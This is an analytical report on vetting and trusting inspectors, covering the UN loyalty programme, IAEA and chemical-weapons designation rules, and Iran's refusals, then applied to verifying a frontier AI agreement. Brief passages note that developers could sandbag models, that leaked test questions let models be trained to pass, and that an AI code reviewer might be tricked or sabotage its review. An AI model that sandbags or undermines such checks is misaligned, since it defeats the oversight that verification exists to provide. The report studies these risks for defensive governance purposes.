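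Under the order as later presidents amended it, the UN sent the name of each American employee or candidate to the State Department. For minor jobs of up to six months, officials searched only the department's own files. For other jobs, they also searched the files of the FBI and other investigative and intelligence agencies. If they found anything derogatory, the FBI carried out a full field investigation. A loyalty board then offered the person a hearing and sent the UN an advisory opinion, with as much of its reasoning as security allowed.

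The loyalty board and the Secretary-General were supposed to apply different tests. The board asked whether there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. The Secretary-General asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was, or was likely to be, engaged in subversion. Matthews thought this difference would help persuade other countries that the United States was not destroying the Secretary-General's independence, but he also hoped that the American information would lead the Secretary-General to the same conclusion as the board.

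Matthews listed India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France among the governments with considerable reservations about the lawyers' advice. Members of several delegations privately feared that following it would give governments so much control over their nationals on the UN staff that the staff could not stay independent. Matthews expected most states to accept the advice only if they became convinced that American support for the UN depended on it. That support was at risk, since Congress might withhold funds and a senator had introduced a bill to make it a crime for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance.

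The dismissed staff appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal. A newspaper report of July 1953, *Appeals By American Employees*, described nine of them arguing their cases in public and said that eleven more were appealing. The Tribunal decided in favour of eleven people and awarded them about $180,000 in all. The United States did not want the UN to pay. In December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly had the right to refuse payment.

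The Court ruled in July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had to honour the Tribunal's awards when it adopted the budget, because it had set up the Tribunal as a real court to settle disputes between staff and the Secretary-General. A later case note, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, identifies the independence of the international civil service as the principle behind the opinion. Member states responded to the ruling by adding a review procedure to the Tribunal's statute, which allowed a committee of states to send Yakimetz's case to the Court three decades later.

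The opinion contradicted what at least one American official had expected. State Department files record a Mr Ingram saying that, after the three lawyers' report, the Secretary-General could remove disloyal Americans without being bound by the tribunal. In practice the Secretary-General could remove staff whom a government distrusted, but the organization had to pay if the tribunal found the removal unlawful.

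People who never got a job had no such remedy at the UN, and the programme affected them most. *Hinton v. Devine* (Troutman, 1986), the American judgment that struck the programme down, cited testimony to Congress that only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds by 1963. But the witness added that "in many instances" organizations had decided not to select someone for that reason. The UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete, so an advisory opinion could work as a veto. A rejected candidate might never learn what the opinion said.

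Two applicants eventually defeated the programme in American courts. One of them, a doctor named David Ozonoff, underwent a full FBI investigation in 1970 before the World Health Organization (WHO) hired him for six months to write a monograph. He wanted to work there again without another investigation. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak*, Breyer (1984) ruled for an appeals court that the order was so broad and vague that it discouraged lawful political speech. One of the order's grounds for doubting a person's loyalty was "advocacy" of sedition, a phrase that Breyer thought could cover almost anything. He also noted that WHO apparently had no similar screening agreement with any other country.

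William Hinton, a farmer who had written several books about China, advised a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia from 1980 to 1982, receiving a new loyalty clearance each year. In 1983 his clearance did not come, and the Food and Agriculture Organization did not hire him. The clearance programme was meant to protect American interests, but Hinton returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government. After he sued, Judge Troutman held the entire order requiring these clearances unconstitutional.

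The government had argued that without screening, an organization might put a disloyal American on a "balanced" team and wrongly believe that the team fairly represented American interests. Troutman thought this amounted to a test of political orthodoxy. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the UN Charter, under which the American on a team does not represent the United States. The programme screened for disloyalty to the United States, but other member states had more reason to worry about Americans who were too loyal to it, and no American agency was going to investigate that.

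*U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that the court banned the government from advising any third party, including international organizations, on the loyalty of Hinton or any other US citizen. The government then moved to drop its appeal. Although the programme has ended, the National Archives' text of the executive order notes no revocation, and in May 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operations of the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board* still contained rules on the board's officers, hearings and quorum.

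### Clearances among allies

NATO and the European Union both have multinational staffs who handle secrets, and both rely on national clearances rather than running a large investigative service of their own. An official who needs NATO information classified as confidential or higher must first have a clearance from her own country's security authority. An EU official's member state investigates her and tells her institution whether she may have access, and the institution then authorizes access for her particular job. EU rules limit clearances to five years for top-secret information and ten for the levels below it.

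Common standards let NATO members rely on one another's security clearances. Members agree on what an investigation must cover and on how to store and mark documents, and NATO's security office inspects national arrangements. A German official in Brussels can share a secret paper with a Portuguese colleague because Germany trusts Portugal to have checked him and to want the paper kept safe, as both governments mainly fear the same outsiders.

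The system fails badly when that trust is misplaced. Herman Simm ran the department of Estonia's defence ministry that protected NATO secrets and handled clearances, and NATO's other members relied on its work for years while he was spying for Russia. An Estonian court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

Estonia wanted to catch Simm because he was betraying it too, but a national clearance offers no protection against a spy who works for the government that issued it. In October 2025 Direkt36, De Tijd and other European news outlets reported that Hungarian intelligence had tried during the 2010s to recruit Hungarians working for the European Commission. If the reports are right, a Hungarian clearance would not have protected the Commission, since the government vouching for the officials was also trying to recruit them.

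An arms inspectorate would constantly have trouble with security screening, because its most important members are usually rivals. An agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little without both the United States and China. Neither would let the other decide who is fit to see its laboratories' secrets, and each would want to keep its security files closed. They could still agree on common standards for vetting, and on penalties for a state that vouched for a spy. But neither could check how the other applied the standards without access to the other's security service.

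### What a screening test can achieve

Even if an inspectorate had a good test for spies and the right to use it on everyone, the benefit would depend heavily on how many of the people tested were spies. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. For this example, the council assumed a more accurate test than it thought the evidence supported.

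Examiners have to choose how suspicious a result must be before a person fails. If they set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, they also fail 1,598 loyal employees, about 16 per cent. Only one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If they set it high enough to fail only 39 loyal employees, they miss 8 of the 10 spies.

The share of flagged people who are spies is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of spies in the group, s is the share of spies whom the test flags, and f is the share of innocent people whom it flags. With the low threshold, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16. In the council's group p is only 0.001, so only about 0.5% of the people flagged are spies.

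A rival government's nominees could be a very different group. In a hypothetical pool of 100 such nominees, 25 are intelligence officers, the share that the 1985 Senate study gave for Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat. The table applies the council's two thresholds to both groups.

| Group and threshold | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies who pass | Share of flagged people who are spies |
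|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, low threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 employees, high threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 5% |
| 100 nominees, low threshold | 20 | 12 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 100 nominees, high threshold | 5 | fewer than 1 | 20 | about 94% |

With the low threshold, the test looks far more useful for the nominees, flagging 32 people, of whom 20 are officers. But an organization that rejected all 32 would wrongly reject 12 honest people and still admit 5 officers among the 68 who passed. A nominee who passes has a 7 per cent chance of being an officer, which makes him about fifteen times as likely to be a spy as an employee in the larger group who fails the test.

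In this example, knowing which government sent the person provides most of the information, and the test adds to it. A national service can freely take the sending government into account, but an international organization that did so would be treating an honest chemist as a probable spy because of her nationality.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for American agencies to rely on when screening employees. It recommended that if agencies used them at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation. An inspectorate would again depend on governments to carry out that investigation. The council thought the tests could deter some people and prompt others to confess, partly because people believe they work. This might help with an inspector who is tempted to sell a secret, but it is less likely to work on an officer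 whose government has prepared him for the test.

The illustrative figures are also too optimistic if the officers have trained to beat the test. The council warned that people can deliberately alter every bodily response that a polygraph measures, and that serious opponents have the motive and resources to learn how. Suppose training halves the test's success with the 25 officers, so that it flags 10 and passes 15. It still flags 12 innocent nominees, which is more than the number of spies it catches. If the officers learn to fail no more often than honest people, the test flags only 4 of them and is useless.

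False alarms could also increase. The council found evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or whom others believe to be guilty, may react as liars are expected to. Honest nominees from a state known for sending spies might well fit both descriptions.

Background checks are at least as vulnerable to this kind of preparation. A government can supply the school records, the former employer and the referee, and it can correct the story after each failed attempt. Cherkasov's superiors went further and gave him a Brazilian identity. Anyone who judged the risk by his passport would have grouped him with Brazilian applicants, among whom spies are so rare that a failed test would most likely have looked like a false alarm.

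## The inspected state's right to refuse inspectors

A state can usually refuse an inspector before he enters a plant it controls. In a procedure called designation, the inspecting organization proposes him to the state, which accepts or refuses. This works as a second round of screening. The inspector's home state may have vetted him already, but the inspected state has the most to lose from a spy and so has the strongest reason to look for one.

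### How designation works

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreements with the IAEA that follow INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s that sets out the steps for refusing an inspector.

1. The IAEA's Director General writes to the state with the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of the official he proposes.
2. The state has 30 days to tell him whether it accepts.
3. If it accepts, he may designate the official as an inspector for that state, which must issue any visa as quickly as possible.
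4. If it refuses, the agency proposes someone else.
5. The state may also object at any later time. The agency then withdraws the designation and proposes a replacement.
6. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, for "appropriate action".

The state never has to give a reason for refusing an inspector, and the model agreement does not define "appropriate action". States insisted on this veto early. An IAEA document on inspectors that predates the model agreement already included the 30-day limit, the alternative proposals and the referral to the Board.

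The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, but they leave a state less room to obstruct.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days after receiving the proposal | 30 days after acknowledging the list of names |
| No answer | No designation | Counts as acceptance |
| Reasons | Not required | Optional |
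| Objection to an inspector already designated | At any time | At any time, but takes effect after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | No rule against it | Forbidden for anyone on the team list |
| Refusals that hamper inspections | Director General can refer them to the Board | Director-General must refer them to the Executive Council |

Under the nuclear rules, a state can block an inspector by not replying. Many states have since accepted an additional protocol under which three months' silence counts as acceptance, but Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

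Both organizations tell the state in advance who is coming, so without the ban on late objections, a government could reject the one chemist likely to recognize what was in a tank. The IAEA names its inspectors a week ahead for most routine visits and as little as 24 hours ahead for the most sensitive plants. The model agreement does not stop a state from objecting at that point.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also bars nationals of the accusing and inspected states from challenge inspection teams, so neither government has to cause offence by refusing them. In exceptional cases, the inspected state may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site, which keeps the rest of the team out of those areas without removing anyone from the inspection.

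### Iran's refusals

On 14 September 2023, at an IAEA Board meeting, 63 member states called on Iran to meet its legal obligations immediately. The same day, France, Germany and the United Kingdom announced that they would keep sanctions due to end in October. Two days later, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*, Iran withdrew the designation of several inspectors.

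Grossi (2023), the IAEA's Director General, wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, counting one earlier withdrawal. He did not say how many inspectors this latest decision affected, but he said they had unique knowledge of enrichment technology. He conceded that the safeguards agreement allowed Iran to remove them but called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented". Dawn (2023) cited an unnamed diplomat in Vienna as saying that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no American or British members. Iran's Tasnim news agency also reported that the inspectors were French and German. If so, the team no longer had anyone from the four countries that had led the criticism of Iran.

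Iranian officials gave two explanations for the refusals. A foreign ministry spokesman accused the four governments of using the Board for their political goals, which makes the refusals look like retaliation. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, instead said the inspectors had "politically oriented agendas". *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* (Davenport, 2023) reports no evidence for his claim.

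In December Eslami said that Iran had accepted 120 inspectors, according to Iran International, a London-based Persian-language outlet critical of Iran's government. His figure does not contradict Grossi's. Perhaps only a handful of the 120 knew centrifuges well enough to notice a small change in how Iran had connected them, and the others could not replace those few.

The Board took no action in November 2023, although Grossi called the exclusions a "very serious blow". In June 2024, nearly nine months after the withdrawals, the Board called on Iran to reverse them. Eslami answered that Iran's position "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's February 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Grossi did get a small concession, Iran's agreement to consider four additional experienced inspectors, which he welcomed in a statement published by the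 IAEA (2024). Iran never conceded the principle, and the Permanent Mission of Iran's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the withdrawals "a sovereign prerogative", argued that they affected only a few people, and said that Iran was ready to accept new designations.

### The accusations of 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iranian politicians then accused the inspectors of spying. Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the parliament's national security committee, said body searches turned up microchips in inspectors' shoes every time they entered a nuclear site. He also said IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi had given Iranian data to Western states. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP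 alleges* (2025) reports no evidence for either claim. Nabavian argued that outsiders could not otherwise have known about sites such as Natanz, but he also listed foreign satellites and spies among their sources.

The IAEA confirmed in a September 2025 report that Iran's complaint about Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, was based on a real incident. After an inspection on 14 May, inspectors kept some pages of a design questionnaire, the form on which a state describes a plant to the agency, and took them to Vienna instead of returning them to the agency's working place at Fordow. The agency returned them to the Iranian authorities on 26 May and expressed regret the next day. On 14 August, after the United States bombed Fordow, Iran objected to the continued designation of two inspectors, declaring that they had breached the safeguards agreement.

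The IAEA called this unjustified. It acknowledged that the pages described part of the plant's interior but said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security, and that nobody had breached confidentiality. The agency was judging its own staff. The model agreement lets a state ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information only on the state's premises. The IAEA did not explain whether Iran had claimed this protection for the pages. If Iran had, the mistake was more serious than the agency suggested. But the incident is evidence of careless document handling, not of spying, and nothing in the IAEA's account links the pages to the bombing.

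Iran later let inspectors visit each undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. But Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites and that they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter.

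### Arguments for and against the right

The best argument for the right to refuse is that the inspected state bears the risk. If an inspector steals an industrial process or tells a foreign air force where a laboratory is, the state is harmed while the organization is only embarrassed. The newspaper reports about bombing targets in Iraq suggest that the risk is real.

The state may also know something about a proposed inspector that the organization does not. Its intelligence service may have seen him meet a foreign officer, or have an agent who has read his file. It could not prove this without endangering its source, so a right to refuse him without giving reasons lets it act on what it knows. Refusal also does the inspector less harm than dismissal, because he keeps his job and can work in other countries.

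A state with something to hide has as much reason to refuse a good inspector as a spy, because both find things out. Outsiders cannot easily tell which it has refused, particularly if it gives no reasons. If a state removes an inspector who kept asking about one building, the inspectors who remain may also learn to ask fewer questions, and the organization would not notice because the state has not refused them.

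Refusing whole nationalities also punishes people for their governments' votes and gives the state only partial protection. In November 2026 Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. That much money could tempt an inspector from any country.

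### Remedies for abuse

An agreement could allow a state to refuse inspectors only before their appointment, and to remove them afterwards only for proven misconduct. Under this rule, Iran could not have removed the enrichment experts in 2023 merely by objecting to them. But the state would have to decide from little more than a CV. It learns much more by escorting inspectors around its plants, and if it could not act on that knowledge, it would probably refuse more people at the start.

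A state with a limited number of refusals would save them for the inspectors it most suspects. American courts set a similar limit when they let lawyers reject a few jurors without explanation. The limit would have to apply to each speciality separately. Otherwise, if Iran could refuse one in ten of the 120 inspectors assigned to it, it could use all 12 refusals on enrichment experts.

The agreement could also require a state to give a neutral panel its reasons for refusing an inspector, in confidence. This would work well for accusations like those of 2025, because the panel could examine the pages from Fordow and ask to see a microchip. But a government is unlikely to show secret intelligence to a panel of foreigners, so the agreement could allow each state a few unexplained refusals and require reasons for the rest.

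Finally, each state could approve in advance a list of more inspectors than the organization needs, grouped by skill. If the state refused one, the organization would send the next person with the same skill. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to accept enough inspectors to allow for rotation, but this rule covers only their number, not their skills. The list is probably the most useful of the four remedies because it keeps the team competent whatever the state's motive for refusing someone. However, it works only if substitutes are available, and like the other three, it cannot help when a state closes the site to everyone.

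### Two rivals and an AI agreement

All four remedies depend on the inspected state objecting to only a few of the qualified people. Under an agreement on frontier AI, the United States and China might each refuse all inspectors from the other country and its allies. The table shows what could happen to a pool of 100 qualified experts. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the organization bars inspectors from inspecting their own country.

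| Nationality | Experts | Can inspect in the United States | Can inspect in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| US allies | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Chinese | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China's allies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Other states | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 10 |

Inspections in the United States would still have 26 experts, but 20 of them would come from American allies, and China might not believe their findings. Only six people could inspect both countries. If the work required specialists in chips, training code, model testing and computer security, those six would provide one or two for each subject, and one resignation could leave a subject uncovered.

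Allowing refusals only before appointment would change nothing between the United States and China, because each government would refuse everyone it wanted to on the first day. A pre-approved list acceptable to both would contain very few names. If a panel reviewed China's refusal of an American expert, China would argue that his government would badly want to know what he had seen in a Chinese laboratory. The panel could not dismiss this as prejudice, because governments have used their nationals in international organizations in this way.

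Limiting the number of inspectors a state can refuse would preserve expertise that the inspectorate would otherwise lose. If China could refuse only ten people, 50 Americans and citizens of US allies would remain available to inspect it. But China would have to admit people it expected their own governments to debrief, and it might prefer not to sign the agreement. The United States and China could instead negotiate numbers, with each accepting, say, five of the other's experts. This would resemble the mutual inspections under the INF Treaty, except that the international organization would issue the report.

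Facilities abroad would further reduce the choice of inspectors. When one state has a chemical facility on another's territory, both states must accept the inspectors. A similar rule for AI could give two governments a veto over who inspects an American company's data centre in the Gulf.

The organization could train more people from states that neither rival distrusts. This would take years, and the trainees would need experience with frontier models, which they could get mainly at companies in the two rival countries. An engineer from Singapore who had spent five years at an American laboratory might no longer seem neutral to China. The six experts whom both sides accepted would also see both sides' secrets, so every intelligence service and AI company would have more reason to recruit them than to recruit anyone else in the pool.

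## What an inspector could learn at a frontier AI developer

An inspector acceptable to both the United States and China could work inside the AI laboratories of both countries. How much secret information she could take home depends partly on her loyalty and partly on its size, since some secrets would fill a disk drive and others could be stated in a sentence.

### How secrets could leave with a person

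| Secret | Typical size | How it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes or more for a large model | Storage device or network |
| Training data | Up to petabytes, though the recipe for choosing and mixing it may fill a page | Device or network for the data, memory for the recipe |
| Code | Thousands of lines or more | Device, photographs, or memory for the main ideas |
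| Algorithmic secrets | A sentence to a few pages | Memory |
| Site layout and security weaknesses | A sketch or a short list | Memory, with a drawing made later |
| Test results | A few numbers or sentences | Memory |

To protect a large model's weights from an inspector, a developer mainly has to control devices and network access, because there are too many weights to memorize or photograph. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights in 2025, has about a trillion. An inspector who memorized one every second without stopping would need almost 32,000 years, and photographing them at 2,000 to a screen would take 500 million pictures. But at one byte each, the weights would fit on a one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail, and a gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in a little over two hours.

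Those controls do little to protect algorithmic secrets. A 300-word description of a training method takes up about two kilobytes, while the weights of Kimi K2 take up 500 million times as much, and a specialist who understood the description would not need to remember the exact words. The transformer, the design behind most language models, is not a secret, since Google researchers published it in 2017, but it shows how valuable such a description can be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

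The inspector's home state could also test many stolen ideas with little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so one of the most useful things an inspector could learn might be whether a publicly known idea had worked in a very large training run. The developer may have spent millions of dollars to find out, and the inspector could pass on the result in one word.

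Site layouts, security weaknesses and test results are also easy to remember, at least in outline, but they are useful only to someone who can act on them. A developer that learns of a leak can repair a weak lock or change a password, but it cannot undo a rival's knowledge of an algorithm.

### The hardware inspector

A hardware inspector counts the AI chips in a data centre, compares them with what the state declared, and checks how cables connect them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues envisage inspectors checking all the hardware at the start, returning to small parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and making random visits if some checks can only be done on site. Inspectors could not keep recounting everything, because there are millions of AI chips in the world.

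The Oxford report gives two reasons for optimism about this job. Human senses cannot detect a model's weights or code in a running server, so the inspector would observe little beyond what the agreement sent her to examine, such as the building's layout, the chips and their connections. States have also accepted inspectors at more sensitive places, notably under the INF Treaty, after long negotiations over what the inspectors could see.

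The first reason is convincing for weights and algorithms but less so for the site itself. The connections between chips indicate how many can work together on one model, and therefore how large a model the developer could train. The inspector needs this information for her report, and her home state's intelligence service would also want it. An inspector who visited thirty data centres would also learn more about a country's computing capacity than she could from any single visit.

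An inspector would learn the building's layout, including where power and cooling enter, which could help an attacker. Reports that inspectors' information was used to choose bombing targets in Iraq give states a reason to take this risk seriously. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let states use force, as a last resort, to disable or destroy chips used in violation of it. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object if a rival can learn where all their chips are, and they advise states to keep military equipment away from AI sites.

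The INF precedent is only partly reassuring. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the missile factory, whereas an AI hardware inspector would walk between the server racks. The precedent still partly applies, because other INF inspectors did enter missile bases under detailed rules.

The optimism also assumes that the inspector brings in no equipment. She could do much more harm with a hidden camera or a small device plugged into a server. An escort and a thorough search can deal with most of this risk, and neither requires anyone to judge her loyalty. Her job is still the easiest of the three for an inspected state to accept.

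### The observer of model tests

An inspector may watch a developer's staff test what a model can do, for example whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The results alone are sensitive because they would show a rival how far the developer has progressed and where its model is weak. If the inspector sees a series of questions get past the model's safeguards, she can remember them, and they may also work on a publicly available version.

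An inspector who only watches a developer test its model may miss a dangerous ability, because the developer can hide it by making the model perform badly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that effective tests may require evaluators to train the model further or examine its internal workings. To find out whether the developer has held the model back, an inspector must at least ask how staff prepared it, and the answers may reveal the developer's methods.

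The observer also learns the test questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a developer that knew them in advance could prepare its model to pass. An observer who sympathized with the inspected state could therefore help it cheat by passing on the questions, just as a warning to Iraq could ruin a surprise inspection. Inspectorates usually worry instead about inspectors who steal the inspected state's secrets.

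### The assessor

An assessor reads the material itself. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the two sides set up a data centre in a neutral country and jointly control everything that enters or leaves it. Automated tests run there first. If the results are inconclusive, an assessor examines parts of the code, data or model that the developer has agreed to show, or summary statistics about them. The assessor then reports each judgement to both sides as one bit of information, indicating only whether the material complies with the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest signalling the answer with a flag that observers could see from outside the building.

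The one-bit limit is very strict. If an assessor made, for illustration, 200 judgements a year, his answers would contain 200 bits, enough to encode 25 letters of ordinary computer text. He would have to give false verdicts to spell out a secret. But the limit applies only to what he sends from the facility. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped, so they consider restricting his later work and, in extreme cases, isolating him.

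They also doubt that a person could add much to what software finds in the largest training sets and models. People are more useful for examining small objects, such as a plan for how a developer will run a model. But an assessor can also remember a document that is short enough to understand fully, so he is hardest to guard against in the work where he is most useful.

Microsoft and Huawei set precedents for this kind of access by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Those governments mostly want to know whether a product they use is safe, but an inspector's home state may want to build a competing model.

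### What AI proposals say about inspectors

Companies' fear of inspectors can defeat an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centres by an international agency. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Most later proposals for AI inspections barely discuss inspectors' recruitment, vetting or loyalty. They deal with companies' distrust mainly by limiting what inspectors can see or carry.

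The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists human-led audits as one of four ways to check developers. It says a third party that everyone trusts may be hard to find, and gives this as a reason to build checks into hardware. It does not discuss how to choose or vet the auditors.

Baker and colleagues note in a footnote to their report that inspectors must not pose a threat to the inspected state. They recommend following the practice of nuclear arms control, in which the inspected side's representatives accompany inspectors continuously. An escort can stop an inspector from opening a cabinet, but she can still learn from what she is officially allowed to read.

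*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that people who work for a foreign government may be difficult to trust, and suggests that rivals could jointly build an AI system to run tests in these people's place. For brief access to code, it mentions inspectors who live on site and have little contact with their home country. This isolation would delay a leak more than prevent it, since the inspectors would eventually go home.

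Scher defines inspectors as employees of the authority that verifies the agreement. Representatives of some member states might staff that authority. He would station full-time auditors inside high-risk organizations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. Those inspectors work for the country where the plant is located, so their example offers little guidance on auditors from a rival state. Scher also considers polygraph tests, but for researchers and officials who might know about secret projects.

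The 2025 draft agreement largely abandons independent inspectors. It bans the largest training runs and requires approval for medium-sized ones, which use between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Before such a run, the developer must show a technical body all its training code and data. Inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" must then be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse.

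These inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Both the inspected state and the accusing state must approve the team for surprise inspections of suspected sites. The articles on training, chips, research and inspections contain no other rule on vetting or loyalty. Perhaps fewer such rules are necessary than at the UN because, as under the INF Treaty, everyone knows whom the inspectors represent.

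Under this draft, surprise inspectors may report only what bears on compliance, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Any trade secret that reaches the technical body could therefore legally reach both governments.

The draft partly addresses this problem by limiting approved runs to training methods on a common list, so an honest developer's code should contain few new algorithms. But an inspector who discovered a forbidden algorithm in a dishonest developer's code would learn the kind of method that the agreement is meant to keep from spreading.

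| Proposal | Who inspects | Main protection against the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Hardware inspectors and assessors | Closed facility, one-bit answers, restrictions after service |
| Baker and colleagues | People working for the verifying side | Escorts, searches and supervised screens |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | International inspectors | Life on site with limited contact home, or automated tests |
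| Scher and colleagues | For training runs, representatives of the United States and China | No removal of data or devices |
| Scher | Employees of the verification authority | Automated review of code |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Auditors of unspecified origin | Hardware checks that need no trusted auditor |

### Tools that limit what people see

The most ambitious tool is confidential computing, which uses a chip's security features to run a program without exposing the data inside it. A test of a model could work as follows.

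1. The developer and the inspectorate both read the program that will run the test and agree to it.
2. The developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and the inspectorate does the same with its questions.
3. The chip decrypts both inside a protected area that neither side can look into.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed result, such as pass or fail.
5. The chip adds a digital signature, which confirms that the result came from the agreed program.

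Confidential computing can let an inspector test a model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried such tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They doubt that current chips could resist a determined state, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board also thinks that confidential computing would probably not withstand every state's capabilities. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of confidential computing and a related technology.

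Inspectors can also check a large record by reading a small sample. The developer first gives them a cryptographic commitment to each part of the record, a short string of characters that will no longer match if the developer later changes that part. For example, if a developer commits to 10,000 parts of a training record and 100 of them are false, inspectors who choose 300 parts at random have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one false part, although they read only 3 per cent of the record. They still have to recognize it as false, and the method cannot reveal a training run that the developer left out of the record.

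In other cases, inspectors need to see the code only once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that an inspector watch a data centre run its usual, approved programs while instruments record its power use and network traffic. The inspector would then monitor only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed substantially. A developer that updated its software every week might have to show its code often.

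Baker and colleagues describe simpler measures that protect the room itself. The inspectorate's staff operate the computers in an inner room, and the developer's side controls an outer room. Guards in the outer room search people for storage devices as they leave, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. Supervisors can check that screens show only what they should. These measures work well against the theft of weights, but they can't stop someone from remembering an algorithm once it has been displayed.

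### The judgement that remains

A program can record that a model failed to answer 500 questions about pathogens, but an expert has to judge whether those were the right questions and whether the developer had tampered with the model. Inspectors also have to interpret rules that no agreement can make completely precise. For instance, if a developer combines two permitted training methods in an unusual way, inspectors must decide whether the combination counts as a new method.

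Scher suggests that an AI system could do some of this work by reading a developer's code and reporting only possible violations, which would keep other details from human inspectors. But inspectors would have to verify that the system had reviewed the right code each time, that nobody could trick it, and that it was not sabotaging the review.

A bare pass or fail is also hard to use in a dispute. If a sealed test finds that China has broken the agreement, China will demand to know why, and other states will hesitate to impose sanctions based on that result alone. Human assessors could investigate, as Harack and colleagues propose, but this would again give people access to the secrets, at a time when relations are most hostile.

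Specialists must also inspect the tools themselves, reading the test program and examining the sealed hardware for hidden functions. They may learn the secret questions or discover a flaw that would let someone extract a model. Automation can therefore greatly reduce the number of people who need access to secrets, but some will still need it.

### Insiders at AI companies

Developers already run similar risks with their own staff. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Google had given him access to confidential files for his job. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He was secretly involved with two technology companies in China at the time.

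The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google used to train large AI models. They contained far more than a hardware inspector could see by walking through a data centre. But they show that hardware can also reveal valuable secrets, especially to an inspector who has design documents explaining it.

In February 2026 American prosecutors announced charges against three engineers accused of taking trade secrets about processors from Google and other technology companies. The prosecutors alleged that the engineers had photographed computer screens, which leaves no record of a file transfer. In August 2025 the AI company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at its competitor OpenAI.

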